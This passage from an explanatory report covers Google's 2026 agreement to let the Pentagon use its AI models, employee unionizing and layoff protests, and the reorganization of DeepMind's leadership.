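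Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Employees had once forced Google to back away from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, but Fortune (2026) judged their influence weaker this time. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, but Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and defense contractors to stop using its products within six months, so Google's managers could already point to a competitor that had been penalized for refusing. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

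On May 5, Fortune reported that DeepMind staff in the UK had voted to unionize over military AI contracts. A union can keep negotiating after a company ignores an open letter, but the vote did not oblige Google to change any contract.

A larger group protested over job security on July 16, when more than 100 employees rallied outside Google's headquarters and union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures addressed to Pichai and three other executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The signers wanted guaranteed severance, the option to take it as extended paid leave, and company-wide buyout offers before any mandatory layoffs. The union also wanted Google to end performance ratings that workers said followed quotas. Google denied forcing ratings into a set distribution.

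Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, said the company was putting profit over its workers. Alphabet's latest quarterly operating income had risen 30% to $39.7 billion, as TechSpot noted, and it had laid off more than 14,000 people since the start of 2023, most of them in 2023. The profit makes it hard to argue that Google had no choice, but it overstates the cash available, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over several years while the company pays for much of it up front. Google had not confirmed that AI was behind its job cuts.

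According to the union, Google had offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began. The union may deserve some credit for the offers, but Schindler's email shows that managers had their own reason to make them. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google also extended the offers to staff in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland from June.

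On August 5, Google reorganized DeepMind. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, reporting to Pichai. Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, with Alphabet as a founding investor. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch target.

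The new titles partly confirmed an existing arrangement. Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and Hassabis had begun handing over management of Gemini soon after starting the project in 2023, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters account based on interviews with seven people. At a DeepMind all-hands on August 6, the two men told staff that their daily work would stay the same but that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab into Google's corporate structure. This worried employees who valued DeepMind's independence.

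One of Cai's sources said senior leaders in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over the company's limited supply of AI chips.

Google published the executives' messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) on the day of the announcement, so reporters could read them without a leak. Most DeepMind employees learned of the change as it became public. Cai relied on people with direct knowledge of the next day's meeting to report what happened there, and Google declined to answer questions about the structural changes or the staff's concerns.
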